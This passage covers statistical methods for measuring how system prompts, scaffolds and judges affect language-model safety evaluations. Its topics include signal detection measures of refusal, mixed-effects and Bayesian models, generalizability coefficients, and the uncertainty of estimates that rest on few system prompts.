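Harm rates alone cannot show whether a system prompt makes a language model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or only more reluctant to answer. To find out, an evaluator must also send harmless requests and record refusals. The evaluator can then add a random slope to the mixed-effects model, which lets the difference in refusals between harmful and harmless requests vary from one system prompt to another.

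Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, has names for the two possible changes. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied it to refusals. Refusing an unsafe request is a hit, with rate H, and refusing a safe one is a false alarm, with rate FA. The two measures are:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

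c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a rate into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, so z(50%) = 0 and z(90%) = 1.28. A higher d′ means the model's refusals better separate unsafe requests from safe ones. A lower criterion, c, means the model refuses more of both. The next table compares a baseline with two hypothetical system prompts.

| System prompt | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
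|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90% | 10% | 2.6 | 0 |
| More willing to refuse | 96% | 22% | 2.6 | −0.5 |
| Better at discriminating | 96% | 4% | 3.5 | 0 |

Both changes raise refusals of harmful requests to 96%. The two system prompts would therefore score the same on a test with only harmful requests, although one makes the model refuse more than a fifth of legitimate users' requests.

The same quantities appear in a mixed model if the evaluator replaces the logit with its close relative, the probit. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) writes signal detection in this form for a memory test, with response probabilities of Φ(d′/2 − c) for old items and Φ(−d′/2 − c) for new ones. Φ is the reverse of z and turns a point on the normal curve back into a rate. For refusals, the evaluator sets h to +½ for harmful requests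 and −½ for harmless ones:

P(refusal) = Φ[(β₀ + u₀ₛ) + (β₁ + u₁ₛ) × h + v_r]

For a request of typical difficulty, the criterion under system prompt s is −(β₀ + u₀ₛ) and d′ is β₁ + u₁ₛ. The standard deviation of u₀ₛ describes how much system prompts change the tendency to refuse, and the standard deviation of u₁ₛ describes how much they change discrimination. The model also estimates the correlation between the two effects. In lme4, the random-effects terms are `(1 + h | system_prompt) + (1 | request)`, and the link is probit. With a logit link, the coefficients have the same interpretation but are roughly 1.7 times as large.

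These values are not directly comparable with d′ computed from pooled refusal rates. If the request effects have a standard deviation of 1, a d′ of 3.6 for typical requests corresponds to about 2.6 in the pooled rates. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) extends the idea to graded evidence. It fits a curve to the rate at which a model answers yes against a score for each question, and treats the curve's slope as the counterpart of d′ and its crossing point as that of c.

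Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models under eight families of system prompt, including ones that prioritize answering, refusing or asking for clarification. Each family had three levels of clarity, with three wordings per level. The criterion averaged 0.55 under the prompts that prioritized answering and 0.30 under those that prioritized refusal, and it was lower under the refusal prompts for all 13 models. If d′ is 2.4, this shift raises the refusal rate from 74% to 82% for unsafe requests and from 4% to 7% for safe ones. Clearer instructions also lowered the criterion but left d′ almost unchanged, at 2.36 for vague instructions and 2.41 for the most explicit.

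The result suggests that u₀ₛ is likely to vary more than u₁ₛ. The study doesn't estimate either standard deviation for deployed system prompts, because it used fixed-effect models and prompts designed to isolate one priority at a time. Its d′ also measures only refusal, so a model that recognizes a dangerous request and offers a safe alternative counts as not having refused.

Gupta and Tanwisuth computed d′ and c separately for each condition. This fails when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite, so they added 0.5 to each count of refusals and 1 to each total. A mixed model doesn't need this correction for an individual system prompt, because partial pooling keeps the prompt's estimate finite.

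### Likelihood and Bayesian fitting

Programs such as lme4 fit the model by maximum likelihood. For any proposed β₀ and σ_u, the program calculates how probable the observed counts would be, averaging over the possible values of each u_s. It searches for the pair that makes the counts most probable, then uses that pair to estimate each system prompt's effect. Maximum likelihood is fast and requires no prior beliefs, but the standard intervals for individual effects treat the estimated σ_u as exact.

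In a Bayesian fit, the evaluator specifies a prior distribution for each parameter, and a sampling algorithm then draws thousands of combinations of parameter values that are plausible given the priors and the data. The evaluator can compute a quantity from each draw, such as the population mean, a system prompt's rate or the share of system prompts above 10%. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty about that quantity, including the part that comes from uncertainty about σ_u. The two approaches usually agree when there are many system prompts, but with 20, the prior for σ_u can affect the answer.

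Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) built *HiBayES*, a Bayesian framework for AI evaluations, at the UK AI Security Institute. The package reads logs from Inspect and includes ready-made models, health checks and plots. By default it runs four separate sampling chains so that the evaluator can check that they agree. R-hat, the standard diagnostic for agreement, should be close to 1. There should also be few or no "divergences", which are warnings that the algorithm could not explore part of the distribution properly.

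Luettgau and colleagues also recommend a prior predictive check, in which the evaluator simulates results from the priors alone and judges whether they look reasonable. This matters when the priors come from another task. In one of their examples, the priors for benchmark accuracy centre on 50% and imply well under a 1% chance that the mean is below 4%. The prior for the spread between subject areas, a half-normal distribution with a scale of 0.1, gives practically no probability to a standard deviation of 0.8. Thousands of benchmark answers can outweigh such priors, but results from 20 system prompts with few harmful responses might not. A vision experiment, *A psychophysical evaluation of techniques for Mooney image generation* (2024), used a much wider prior for its random effects of participants and images. It was a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, cut off at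 zero, which makes a value of 0.8 quite plausible.

HiBayES also analyses results from GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks, where the tested models usually either passed a task on every attempt or failed it every time. A binomial model without enough variation between tasks fits such data badly. Luettgau and colleagues got a better fit from a beta-binomial model, which draws a separate success rate for each task around the predicted one. Refusals can follow the same pattern if a model always refuses a request under one system prompt and never under another. The interaction term w_sr in the model above allows for this extra variation, much as the separate success rates do in the beta-binomial model.

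Some of the framework's advantages don't depend on the hierarchical model. When Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. The average over all questions is about 78%, while their model's estimate of overall performance is halfway between the scores for the two subjects. The figures differ because the average weights each question equally and the model weights each subject equally. An evaluator could choose either weighting without a mixed model.

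The rule for declaring two models equivalent is also questionable. It requires one model's interval to lie entirely within the other's, but a model with very little data has an interval wide enough to contain almost any other. If the interval for one model's harm rate is 1% to 12% and the interval for another's is 3% to 5%, the evaluator has not learned that the two models are equally safe.

### What evaluators have gained from these models

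Keller and colleagues fitted a generalized linear mixed model, which is a mixed model with a link function such as the logit, to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite). The estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to simple averages, often with narrower intervals. The chemistry questions on GPQA-Diamond had the highest estimated difficulty for the tested models, and estimated difficulty was only weakly related to the question writers' labels.

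A mixed-effects model can also show how tests with the same average score differ. A set of language models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading small tables and judging logical arguments. NIST reports that performance varied more from question to question on the table task, while on the logic task the models were less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly. A safety evaluator can similarly separate variation between system prompts from variation within each one. A developer can look for permissive prompts and restrict them if the variation is between prompts, but if it is within them, the model is about equally unpredictable for every operator.

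All these models require the evaluator to specify which observations belong together. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) instead infers the groups from the text of the requests (which it calls "prompts"). It converts each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and groups neighbouring requests into clusters. The number of clusters is unknown, so the paper's Bayesian model averages over many possible values, giving more weight to those that explain the results well. The model assumes that all requests in a cluster share one success rate, and the final score weights every cluster equally.

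In tests on four sets of attacks against two small models with 2.8 billion parameters each, the method reduced the mean absolute prediction error by 4% to 73% compared with the baselines. Treating every request as independent overstated the number of independent samples in these tests by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. In one case, the estimated success rate of the attacks fell from 31% to about 25%.

An evaluator could cluster system prompts in the same way. If eight of the 20 were near-copies of one customer-service template, treating them as eight independent draws would exaggerate the evidence. However, system prompts with similar wording can have different effects, since adding "never" to a sentence barely changes its embedding but may reverse its meaning. Also, if 40% of real deployments use that template, counting it once among 13 clusters would give it far too little weight in the population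 mean. Clustering differs from partial pooling because it pools requests completely within each cluster and shares no information between clusters.

### Assumptions and checks

| Assumption | Meaning | How it can fail | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchangeability | Apart from the fixed effects in the model, nothing known in advance marks one system prompt as riskier than another | Personas are riskier than coding prompts, or vary more, and the model has no term for type | Compare estimated effects by type, length and source; add the features that matter and see whether σ_u falls |
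| Normal shape | The effects u_s follow a bell curve on the logit scale | Most system prompts are alike, but a few are far more permissive | Fit other shapes; simulate data from the fitted model and compare them with the real counts |
| Independence | System prompts are separate draws, and responses are unrelated once the model has accounted for the effects | Several system prompts share a template, or repeated responses have no interaction term | Look for near-copies; add a random effect for the template or the interaction and compare the fits |

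Exchangeability can also fail if an evaluator collects more responses under system prompts that look dangerous, because the number of responses then carries information about the harm rate. *Misspecifying the Shape of a Random Effects Distribution* (McCulloch and Neuhaus, 2011) concludes that this mainly biases the intercept and has little effect on the other coefficients.

They reach a similar conclusion about the normal shape. They fitted four shapes for the random effects in a study of high blood pressure in 1,378 women. The coefficient for the trend over time stayed between 0.84 and 0.87, but the intercept ranged from −4.28 to −3.96, a difference that multiplies the odds by 1.4. They also cite calculations in which the intercept was wrong by 20% or more because the true distribution was skewed.

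Their paper is reassuring for most researchers, who care about coefficients and not the intercept, but less so for safety evaluators, who need the intercept to calculate the mean harm rate. If the model also has a random slope, assuming the wrong shape for the distribution of slopes can bias the estimate of their average, which here is the average d′.

McCulloch and Neuhaus show that plotting the estimated effects of all the system prompts is an unreliable way to check whether the true effects form a bell curve. The plot tends to reproduce whatever shape the researcher assumed, because partial pooling pulls the estimates towards that shape.

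Simulating new data avoids that problem. With β₀ = −3.5 and σ_u = 0.8, the model predicts that about five of the 20 system prompts will have no harmful responses in 50. If twelve had none, the evaluator should doubt the model. But the population from the first section, in which nine system prompts in ten have a harm rate of 3% and the tenth has 13%, would produce about four such prompts. An evaluator with 20 system prompts could not reliably tell four from five, so the model can pass this check even when its assumed shape is badly wrong about the most dangerous system prompts.

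## Where does the variation in measured safety come from?

The running example assumes that the true harm rates of system prompts have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Real results mix differences between system prompts with differences between requests, judges and repeated responses, and an evaluator has to separate them. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory to do this for psychological tests, and set it out in a 1972 book. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives an example in which a team ranks ten language models on a reasoning benchmark. When a colleague reruns the evaluation the next day, the top two models swap places, although only details of the procedure, such as the prompt template, have changed.

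### Objects, facets and components

In generalizability theory, the object of measurement is whatever the study compares, and the facets are the conditions that vary during measurement. An evaluator who wants to know which system prompts are risky treats the system prompt as the object and the requests and judges as facets. The system prompt becomes a facet when a developer wants to know which of its models is safest across many system prompts, because the object is then the model.

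The researcher then splits the total variance into one component for the object, one for each facet, one for each interaction between them, and a remainder due to chance. In the crossed version of the running example, the same 50 requests appear under all 20 system prompts, and the requests' harm rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The variances below are in squared percentage points.

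| Component | Variance of one response | Share | Divided by | Variance of the average | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 9 | 2% | 20 | 0.45 | 35% |
| Requests | 25 | 7% | 50 | 0.50 | 38% |
| Interaction and chance | 350 | 91% | 1,000 | 0.35 | 27% |
| Total | 384 | | | 1.30 | |

The total of 1.30 matches the two-way clustered variance calculated earlier for the same design. System prompts account for 2% of the variance of one response but 35% of the variance of the average, because averaging divides each component by the number of levels sampled for that factor.

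A published share of variance is hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether it refers to single responses or to an average. Even when system prompts account for a small share of single-response variance, harm rates can differ widely between them, because scores of 0 and 1 vary a lot by chance. A 2% share, for example, is compatible with harm rates of 1% under some system prompts and 10% under others.

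### The generalizability coefficient

The generalizability coefficient, G, is the share of the variance in the measured scores that reflects real differences between the objects. For system prompts tested with the same n requests, one response each, it is:

G = σ²(system prompts) / [σ²(system prompts) + σ²(interaction and chance) / n]

With 50 requests, G is 9 / (9 + 350/50), or 0.56. If the evaluator repeated the test with 50 new requests, the two sets of measured harm rates would have a correlation of about 0.56.

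The formula for G leaves out the variance between requests because an unusually provocative batch of requests raises every system prompt's rate without changing their ranking. But that variance matters if the evaluator compares each rate with a fixed limit, such as 10%. A second coefficient, usually called the dependability coefficient, includes it by adding 25/50 to the denominator, which gives 0.55 here. In the original layout of the example, each system prompt has its own requests, so the variance between requests counts as error even when the evaluator only wants to rank the system prompts. G is then also 0.55, which is the weight B that partial pooling gave to a system prompt's own data.

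The coefficient G can be very different when the model is the object of measurement. Suppose that several models' mean harm rates across the prompt population have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Suppose also that models react differently to the same system prompt, and that this interaction has a standard deviation of 2 points. With unlimited responses per system prompt, G is 1 / (1 + 4/20), or 0.83, for 20 system prompts and 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.20, for one. A ranking of models based on one system prompt would then mostly reflect how they react to that particular prompt.

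### Models, scaffolds and benchmarks

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, calculated a generalizability coefficient for safety tests. A scaffold is software that calls a language model several times, or gives it tools, in order to complete a task. Gringras tested six models on four benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user expresses) and the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds:

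- In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools.
- In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticizes the first answer, which the first copy may then revise.
- In map-reduce, the model splits the task into parts, answers them separately and combines the results.

The analysis of 60,112 scored responses divides the variance of single responses as follows. (The shares don't add up to 100% because some combinations have missing data.)

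| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model by benchmark | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold by benchmark | 1.5% |
| Model by scaffold | 0.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Remainder | 77.6% |

Scaffolds account for 0.5% of the variation, but their average effects are large enough for a developer to care about. Compared with direct answers, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the share of safe responses by 0.8 percentage points, and map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. Effects of that size account for about 0.5% of the variation when the outcome is a single safe or unsafe response.

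Opposite effects on different models can also cancel out in the averages. On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4 Maverick's by 18.8, while the average change across models was close to zero. For DeepSeek V3.2 on the truthfulness benchmark, the safest and least safe configurations were 47.5 points apart.

The benchmark's large share of the variation mainly reflects how much tests differ in difficulty. Only about a third of direct answers on the sycophancy benchmark were safe. That lowers every model's average without affecting which model is safest, so it is of very little help to a developer choosing between models.

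Part of the map-reduce effect comes from the test format. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question. In a separate experiment, asking the same questions in open-ended form changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points on several benchmarks, although the scoring method also differed.

For the coefficient, the object is the model, and the scaffolds and benchmarks are the facets. Since each has four levels, the formula is:

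G = σ²(models) / [σ²(models) + σ²(model × scaffold)/4 + σ²(model × benchmark)/4 + σ²(remainder)/16]

The estimated G was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The estimated standard deviation between the models' true averages is 2.6 points, which together with this G implies an error of about 4.5 points in each model's average relative to the others. Most of the error arises because models rank differently on different benchmarks.

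The interval is so wide because Gringras computed it by resampling only five models, after leaving out one that had no usable sycophancy results. A typical resample contains only three or four different models. Other reasonable choices gave very different estimates: 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with all six models and a method that can handle missing data, and zero before exclusions. The interval included zero each time. Gringras concludes that a single composite safety score should not decide whether to deploy a model. That seems right for this set of benchmarks, although the data can't show that such a score is useless.

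The 0.251 measures how reliably an average over four scaffolds and four benchmarks distinguishes models. It doesn't measure how reliably a test distinguishes system prompts, or how well a model's score carries over to untested prompts. Gringras used each benchmark's instructions as the system prompt and did not sample any operators' system prompts. Some scaffolds added to the benchmark's instructions or replaced them in certain calls, so the scaffold effects include the effects of changed wording.

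### System prompts written for an experiment

Gupta and Tanwisuth did vary the system prompt, using 72 prompts from the eight families described in the previous section. They measured each model's criterion (its reluctance to refuse) and its d′ (its ability to discriminate).

They report effect sizes as partial eta squared, which is an effect's sum of squares (the variation it accounts for) divided by the total of that sum and the residual sum of squares. Because this calculation leaves out variation due to other factors, partial eta squared can be much larger than the effect's share of all the variation. The table also gives that share, which can be calculated from the published test statistics because every combination of model, family and clarity level appears exactly once.

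| Factor | Criterion: partial eta squared | Criterion: share of all variation | d′: partial eta squared | d′: share of all variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | .942 | 90.9% | .914 | 90.6% |
| Prompt family | .286 | 2.2% | .080 | 0.7% |
| Clarity | .188 | 1.3% | .014 | 0.1% |
| Residual | – | 5.6% | – | 8.5% |

Prompt family had a greater effect on the criterion than on d′ by either measure. But the differences between models were far larger than either of these effects, partly because the 13 models range from small open-weight ones to GPT-6 Astra.

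The effects on d′ were also inconsistent. The family that prioritized answering had a higher average d′ (2.46) than the families that prioritized evidence (2.25) or clarification (2.28), but most other differences between families were not statistically significant, and their direction varied from model to model.

System prompts also changed behaviour that neither measure captures. The share of clarifying questions was 47.4% under the family of prompts that told models to clarify ambiguous requests, compared with 32.3% under the other families. The refusal family had a smaller effect on refusals, which rose from 15.5% to 20.8%.

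Partial eta squared depends on the residual as well as the between-prompt variance, so it can rise when an evaluator adds requests and reduces the noise, even if the system prompts differ no more than before. For prompt family and the criterion, it was .286 with all 13 models, .360 with the ten models that answered all 850 requests, and .215 with only the 28 requests that all 13 models answered.

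The study's 72 system prompts limit what it can show about deployed ones. They isolate one priority at a time, and many are a single sentence, such as "Be safety-first when responding." An operator's system prompt might combine a persona, a list of products, formatting rules and forbidden topics. None of the 72 asks for violent fiction or tells the model to play a character, and instructions like these might produce the highest harm rates.

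The analysis used only fixed effects and pooled the three wordings in each condition. The pooled figures therefore don't show the differences between system prompts of the same kind that the random effect u_s is meant to describe. If a family affected one model more than another, that difference went into the residual.

Because of cost, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tested on only 28 to 30 of the requests. Eight of the 28 requests that all the models received were unsafe. Pooling the three wordings gives 24 responses to unsafe requests in each condition, so a single response changes the refusal rate by about 4 percentage points. The results for these three models are weak evidence on their own, but the overall pattern also held for the ten fully tested models.

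The labels contain errors as well. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, labeled the responses without seeing the requests. In a check of 105 responses from the three frontier models, its final labels agreed with one human rater's 69% of the time. They agreed on 18 of the 21 responses that the rater labeled as refusals, but on only 5 of the 27 that the rater labeled as safe, limited help.

### A rough estimate of the spread

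The published statistics allow a rough calculation of how much refusal rates varied between conditions. The average criterion was 0.51, 0.44 and 0.36 at the three clarity levels. Together with the test statistic for clarity, these averages imply a residual standard deviation of about 0.13. If the families and clarity levels are treated as random draws, the standard deviation is about 0.08 between families and 0.07 between clarity levels, or 0.11 together.

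If the residual is all noise, the standard deviation within a model is 0.11. At the average d′ and criterion, a shift of that size changes the refusal rate for unsafe requests by about 3 percentage points. If the residual instead consists entirely of real differences in how each model reacts to each condition, the standard deviation rises to about 0.16, or 5 points.

A spread of 3 to 5 points in refusal rates is similar to the 3 points assumed for harm rates in the running example, but it doesn't confirm that assumption, because a response can be harmless without being a refusal. Pooling also averages out some of the variation between wordings. Real system prompts could vary more than these because operators want very different things, or less because most have nothing to do with safety.

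### Judges and their instructions

All these estimates depend on judges, whose disagreements can be another large source of variance. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied them with AILuminate, a safety benchmark. He collected responses from four models to 36 requests and kept 141 pairs of request and response, which he calls items. Three language models then judged each item under five wordings of the judge's instructions and three temperatures, eight times per combination, for a total of 50,760 judgments. (Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is.)

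In Messing's results for this benchmark, "prompt" refers to the judge's instructions. He used the same responses throughout and didn't vary the system prompt of the models that wrote them, so we can't tell from a small "prompt" component whether operators' system prompts affect safety.

The latest version of the paper divides the variance of the average safety score:

| Source | Share |
|---|---|
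| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Item by judge | 16.7% |
| Wording of instructions by judge | 12.4% |
| Wording of instructions | under 0.5% |

The April 2026 version reports a similar headline number, but it measures something different. It attributes 43.9% of the variance of single judgments to the item-by-judge interaction, meaning that the judges disagreed about which particular responses were safe. It treats the choice of judge as fixed and leaves the judges' overall strictness out of the total. Disagreements about particular items partly cancel in an average over 141 items, but a judge that is stricter about everything shifts the average. The choice of judge can therefore be the largest source of variance in the average even when disagreements about particular items are the largest source in single judgments.

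The shares also depend on whether the statistical model is linear or logistic and on which judges are used. With about 94% of the responses labelled safe, switching from a linear model to a logistic one raised the item-by-judge share from 44% to 87%. In a separate comparison, the share was 61% with three proprietary frontier models as judges and 28% with three open-weight ones. Messing uses the variance components to project the error of other designs, but the ranking of the sources is more likely to carry over to other tests than the percentages.

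Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, found that wording had much larger effects. Six models each responded once to 400 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. A single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled every response under 12 sets of instructions. Half of the sets asked the judge to assess each claim in a response separately, and half asked for one overall verdict. Half of each group also gave the judge an expert persona. Each of the four combinations had three wordings.

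| Model tested | Lowest to highest harm rate | Difference | Largest difference from rewording alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% to 37.5% | 24.2 points | 20.1 points |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% to 26.6% | 18.6 points | 14.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% to 21.9% | 17.1 points | 13.9 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% to 17.7% | 13.8 points | 10.7 points |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% to 4.2% | 4.2 points | 3.6 points |
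| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% to 5.2% | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |

Most of the variation came from rewording instructions that were meant to be equivalent. It was also concentrated in copyright requests, where harm rates varied by 39.6 points, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. Copyright makes up a quarter of the benchmark, so it alone could move the overall rate by about 10 points.

Messing's small share for wording and Zhang's large swings are less contradictory than they look. DeepSeek V3's 12 harm rates have a standard deviation of about 9 points around a mean of 26%. That spread accounts for only about 4% of the variance of single judgments, and Messing's April version also puts the share for wording below 5%. Zhang's swing is the distance between the two most extreme wordings, which tends to grow as a researcher tries more wordings. Messing tested the benchmark's original instructions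 and a language model's paraphrases of them, and he describes the resulting estimate as a lower bound.

Zhang had no human labels for the disputed responses, so the study can't show which wording is most accurate. It also used a single judge for its main results. A second experiment used three judges but gave each one different wordings, so the effect of the judge can't be cleanly separated from the effect of the wording.

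If a judge is too strict by the same amount under every system prompt, the measured mean harm rate will be too high but the spread will be unaffected. Errors that differ between system prompts, however, will look like differences in safety. For example, a judge might label violent fiction as harmful under a fiction-writing system prompt but make few mistakes under one for tax advice. If such errors have a standard deviation of 2 points and are unrelated to the true rates, the apparent spread in the running example rises from 3 points to √(9 + 4), or 3.6. Collecting more responses would not help detect these errors, but having a second judge or a person label some of the responses could.

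### Repeated responses

Evaluators can separate chance from interaction effects only by repeating requests, as Messing did with 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Differences in difficulty between questions on the same subject accounted for 43% of the variance, differences in which questions each model could answer for 21%, differences between repeated runs for 20%, and paraphrasing the test's instructions for less than 1%.

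The proportions can be quite different for other tasks. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* analysed about 12,000 responses from 12 models and attributed 41% of the variance to the model and 36% to the prompt. Variation among repeated responses from the same model accounted for 10% to 34%.

Even on MMLU, paraphrasing is a narrow way to vary a prompt. Messing cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which changing only the formatting moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The variance between prompts therefore depends on which prompts a researcher includes as well as on the model. An estimate from 20 paraphrases of one system prompt would apply only to paraphrases of that prompt, and would probably understate how much safety varies across different operators' system prompts.

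Setting the temperature to zero reduces chance variation but doesn't reliably remove it. Messing also cites Yuan and colleagues, who found that numerical details of how computers run a model can change accuracy by up to nine points even at temperature zero. Gringras, Zhang, and Gupta and Tanwisuth mostly used temperature zero and collected one response per combination, so they can't separate chance from the interaction.

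### Between-prompt variance in deployment

None of these studies estimates the quantity called τ in the running example. To estimate it, a researcher would have to sample system prompts from those operators use, measure the harm rate under each, and separate real differences between prompts from chance. No published study appears to have done this, although one could exist under different terminology, or a company could have done it internally.

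*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, by Polo, Xu and colleagues, estimates the whole distribution of a model's performance across many prompt variants. That is the right kind of quantity, but the variants are prompt templates for benchmarks rather than system prompts. Gupta and Tanwisuth mention RealGuardrails, a set of tests whose system prompts are adapted from deployed assistants. Those prompts are closer to the right population, but the tests are designed to measure whether models follow their system prompts. RefusalBench, discussed earlier, used a single system prompt.

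Gupta and Tanwisuth collected responses under each of their 72 system prompts separately before pooling them, so researchers could make some progress without new data. Fitting a model to those responses with family and clarity as fixed effects and a random effect for each system prompt would give a between-prompt variance for refusals. That variance would still describe system prompts written for an experiment.

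Developers that host models are better placed to estimate τ for deployment, because they can sample system prompts from their own traffic and test the model with them. They could publish the estimated spread, its uncertainty and the sampling method without revealing any operator's instructions.

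## Can the spread between system prompts be estimated from only a few of them?

When a developer samples system prompts from its own traffic, the number of system prompts limits how precisely it can estimate the spread of their harm rates. Collecting more responses under each system prompt improves the estimate of that prompt's rate, but a developer with five system prompts still has only five rates from which to estimate the spread.

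Suppose the true rates follow a normal distribution and the evaluator knows the rates of J sampled system prompts exactly. If s is their sample standard deviation, (J − 1)s²/τ² follows a chi-square distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of J − 1 squared standard normal values. For 20 system prompts, the middle 95% of that distribution runs from 8.91 to 32.85. Solving for τ gives a 95% interval:

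s × √(19 / 32.85) to s × √(19 / 8.91), or 0.76s to 1.46s

The next table gives the interval for other numbers of system prompts, and its value in percentage points when the estimate is 3 points.

| System prompts | Multiple of the estimate | Rates known exactly | 50 responses per system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 1.8 to 8.6 | 0 to 11.3 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.46 | 2.3 to 4.4 | 1.4 to 5.3 |
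| 50 | 0.84 to 1.25 | 2.5 to 3.7 | 2.0 to 4.3 |

The last column is wider because the evaluator sees only measured rates. With 50 responses per system prompt, the variance of these rates is about 16.5 squared percentage points, of which 9 come from real differences and 7.5 from chance. The evaluator has to estimate the total and subtract 7.5, which shrinks the estimate by almost half but leaves its uncertainty unchanged. With 500 responses under each of 20 system prompts, the interval narrows to 2.2 to 4.5 points. Beyond that, only more system prompts would narrow it much.

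Even these figures are optimistic, because harm rates near zero are rarely normally distributed. In the earlier population, nine in ten system prompts have a harm rate of 3% and the rest have a rate of 13%. A random sample of five contains none of the riskier prompts 59% of the time. Even with unlimited responses to each prompt, an evaluator would then find five identical rates and estimate the spread as zero, although it is actually 3 percentage points. With 20 system prompts, this happens 12% of the time.

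### Estimates of exactly zero

Programs that fit mixed-effects models by maximum likelihood often estimate the between-prompt variance as exactly zero. Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues (2013), in *A Nondegenerate Penalized Likelihood Estimator for Variance Parameters in Multilevel Models*, note that this is especially common with few groups.

Five system prompts might produce 1, 2, 1, 4 and 2 harmful responses out of 50 each. The measured rates have a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points, but chance alone would produce about 2.8 points if every true rate were 4%. The best-fitting between-prompt variance would be negative, which is impossible, so the program estimates it as zero. If true rates follow a beta distribution with the mean and spread of the running example, roughly a third of samples of this size give an estimate of zero. With 20 system prompts, only a few percent do.

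The likelihood shows how little such an estimate proves. Harmful responses are rare, so we can treat the counts as Poisson and let the true rates follow a gamma distribution. After averaging over the unknown mean on a logarithmic scale, the probability of these five counts under a spread of τ, relative to their probability under no spread, is:

R = (1 + x)³(1 + 2x)(1 + 3x) / [(1 + x/5)(1 + 2x/5) … (1 + 9x/5)], where x = (τ/μ)²

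For the running example's spread of 3 points around a mean of 4%, R is 0.46, so the data are almost half as probable under that spread as under no spread. This is too small a difference to conclude that system prompts don't matter. If 20 system prompts showed the same pattern, with each count appearing four times as often, R would fall to 0.014, and the evaluator would have good evidence that the spread is below 3 points.

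If the estimate of zero spread were accepted, partial pooling would estimate every system prompt's rate at 4%, including the one with a measured rate of 8%. The model's standard error for the population mean would be 1.2 points, when the true figure for this design in the running example is 1.8.

Chung and colleagues add a penalty to the likelihood so that the estimated variance can't be zero. When the ordinary estimate is zero, their default penalty raises it by about one standard error. A full Bayesian fit also shows the upper tail of the variance's distribution, which is usually long and which a single best-fitting value misses. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), the variance between agents on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, had a posterior median of 0.19 and a mean of 0.27. For several benchmarks, the 95% interval for the variance between models extended down to zero, so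 the data could not establish that the models differed.

### Clustered standard errors with few system prompts

An evaluator who wants only the population mean can use a clustered standard error, which doesn't require modelling the spread. With few system prompts, this standard error is usually too small, partly because it uses deviations from the sample mean, which lies closer to the sampled rates than the population mean does. If each system prompt has the same number of responses, the estimated variance of the mean is on average 20% too low with five system prompts and 5% too low with 20.

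The standard error also varies from sample to sample, and the usual multiplier of 1.96 doesn't account for this. Even if the rates were normally distributed, a nominal 95% interval would contain the population mean only about 85% of the time with five system prompts and 93% with 20.

Cameron, Gelbach and Miller, who developed the two-way correction described earlier, provide the standard evidence in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors* (2007; in print 2008). They simulated data sets with 30 observations per cluster and tested a true hypothesis about a regression slope at the 5% level, so a valid test should reject it 5% of the time.

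| Method | 5 clusters | 10 clusters | 20 clusters | 30 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the clusters | 42.6% | 47.9% | 49.0% | 47.2% |
| Clustered standard error | 19.5% | 13.2% | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| CR3 correction | 8.8% | 8.4% | 7.2% | 5.7% |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | 5.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

With 20 clusters, the ordinary clustered standard error still produced almost twice as many false positives as intended. Unequal cluster sizes made the problem worse. With five clusters of 10 observations and five of 50, the false positive rate was 18.3%.

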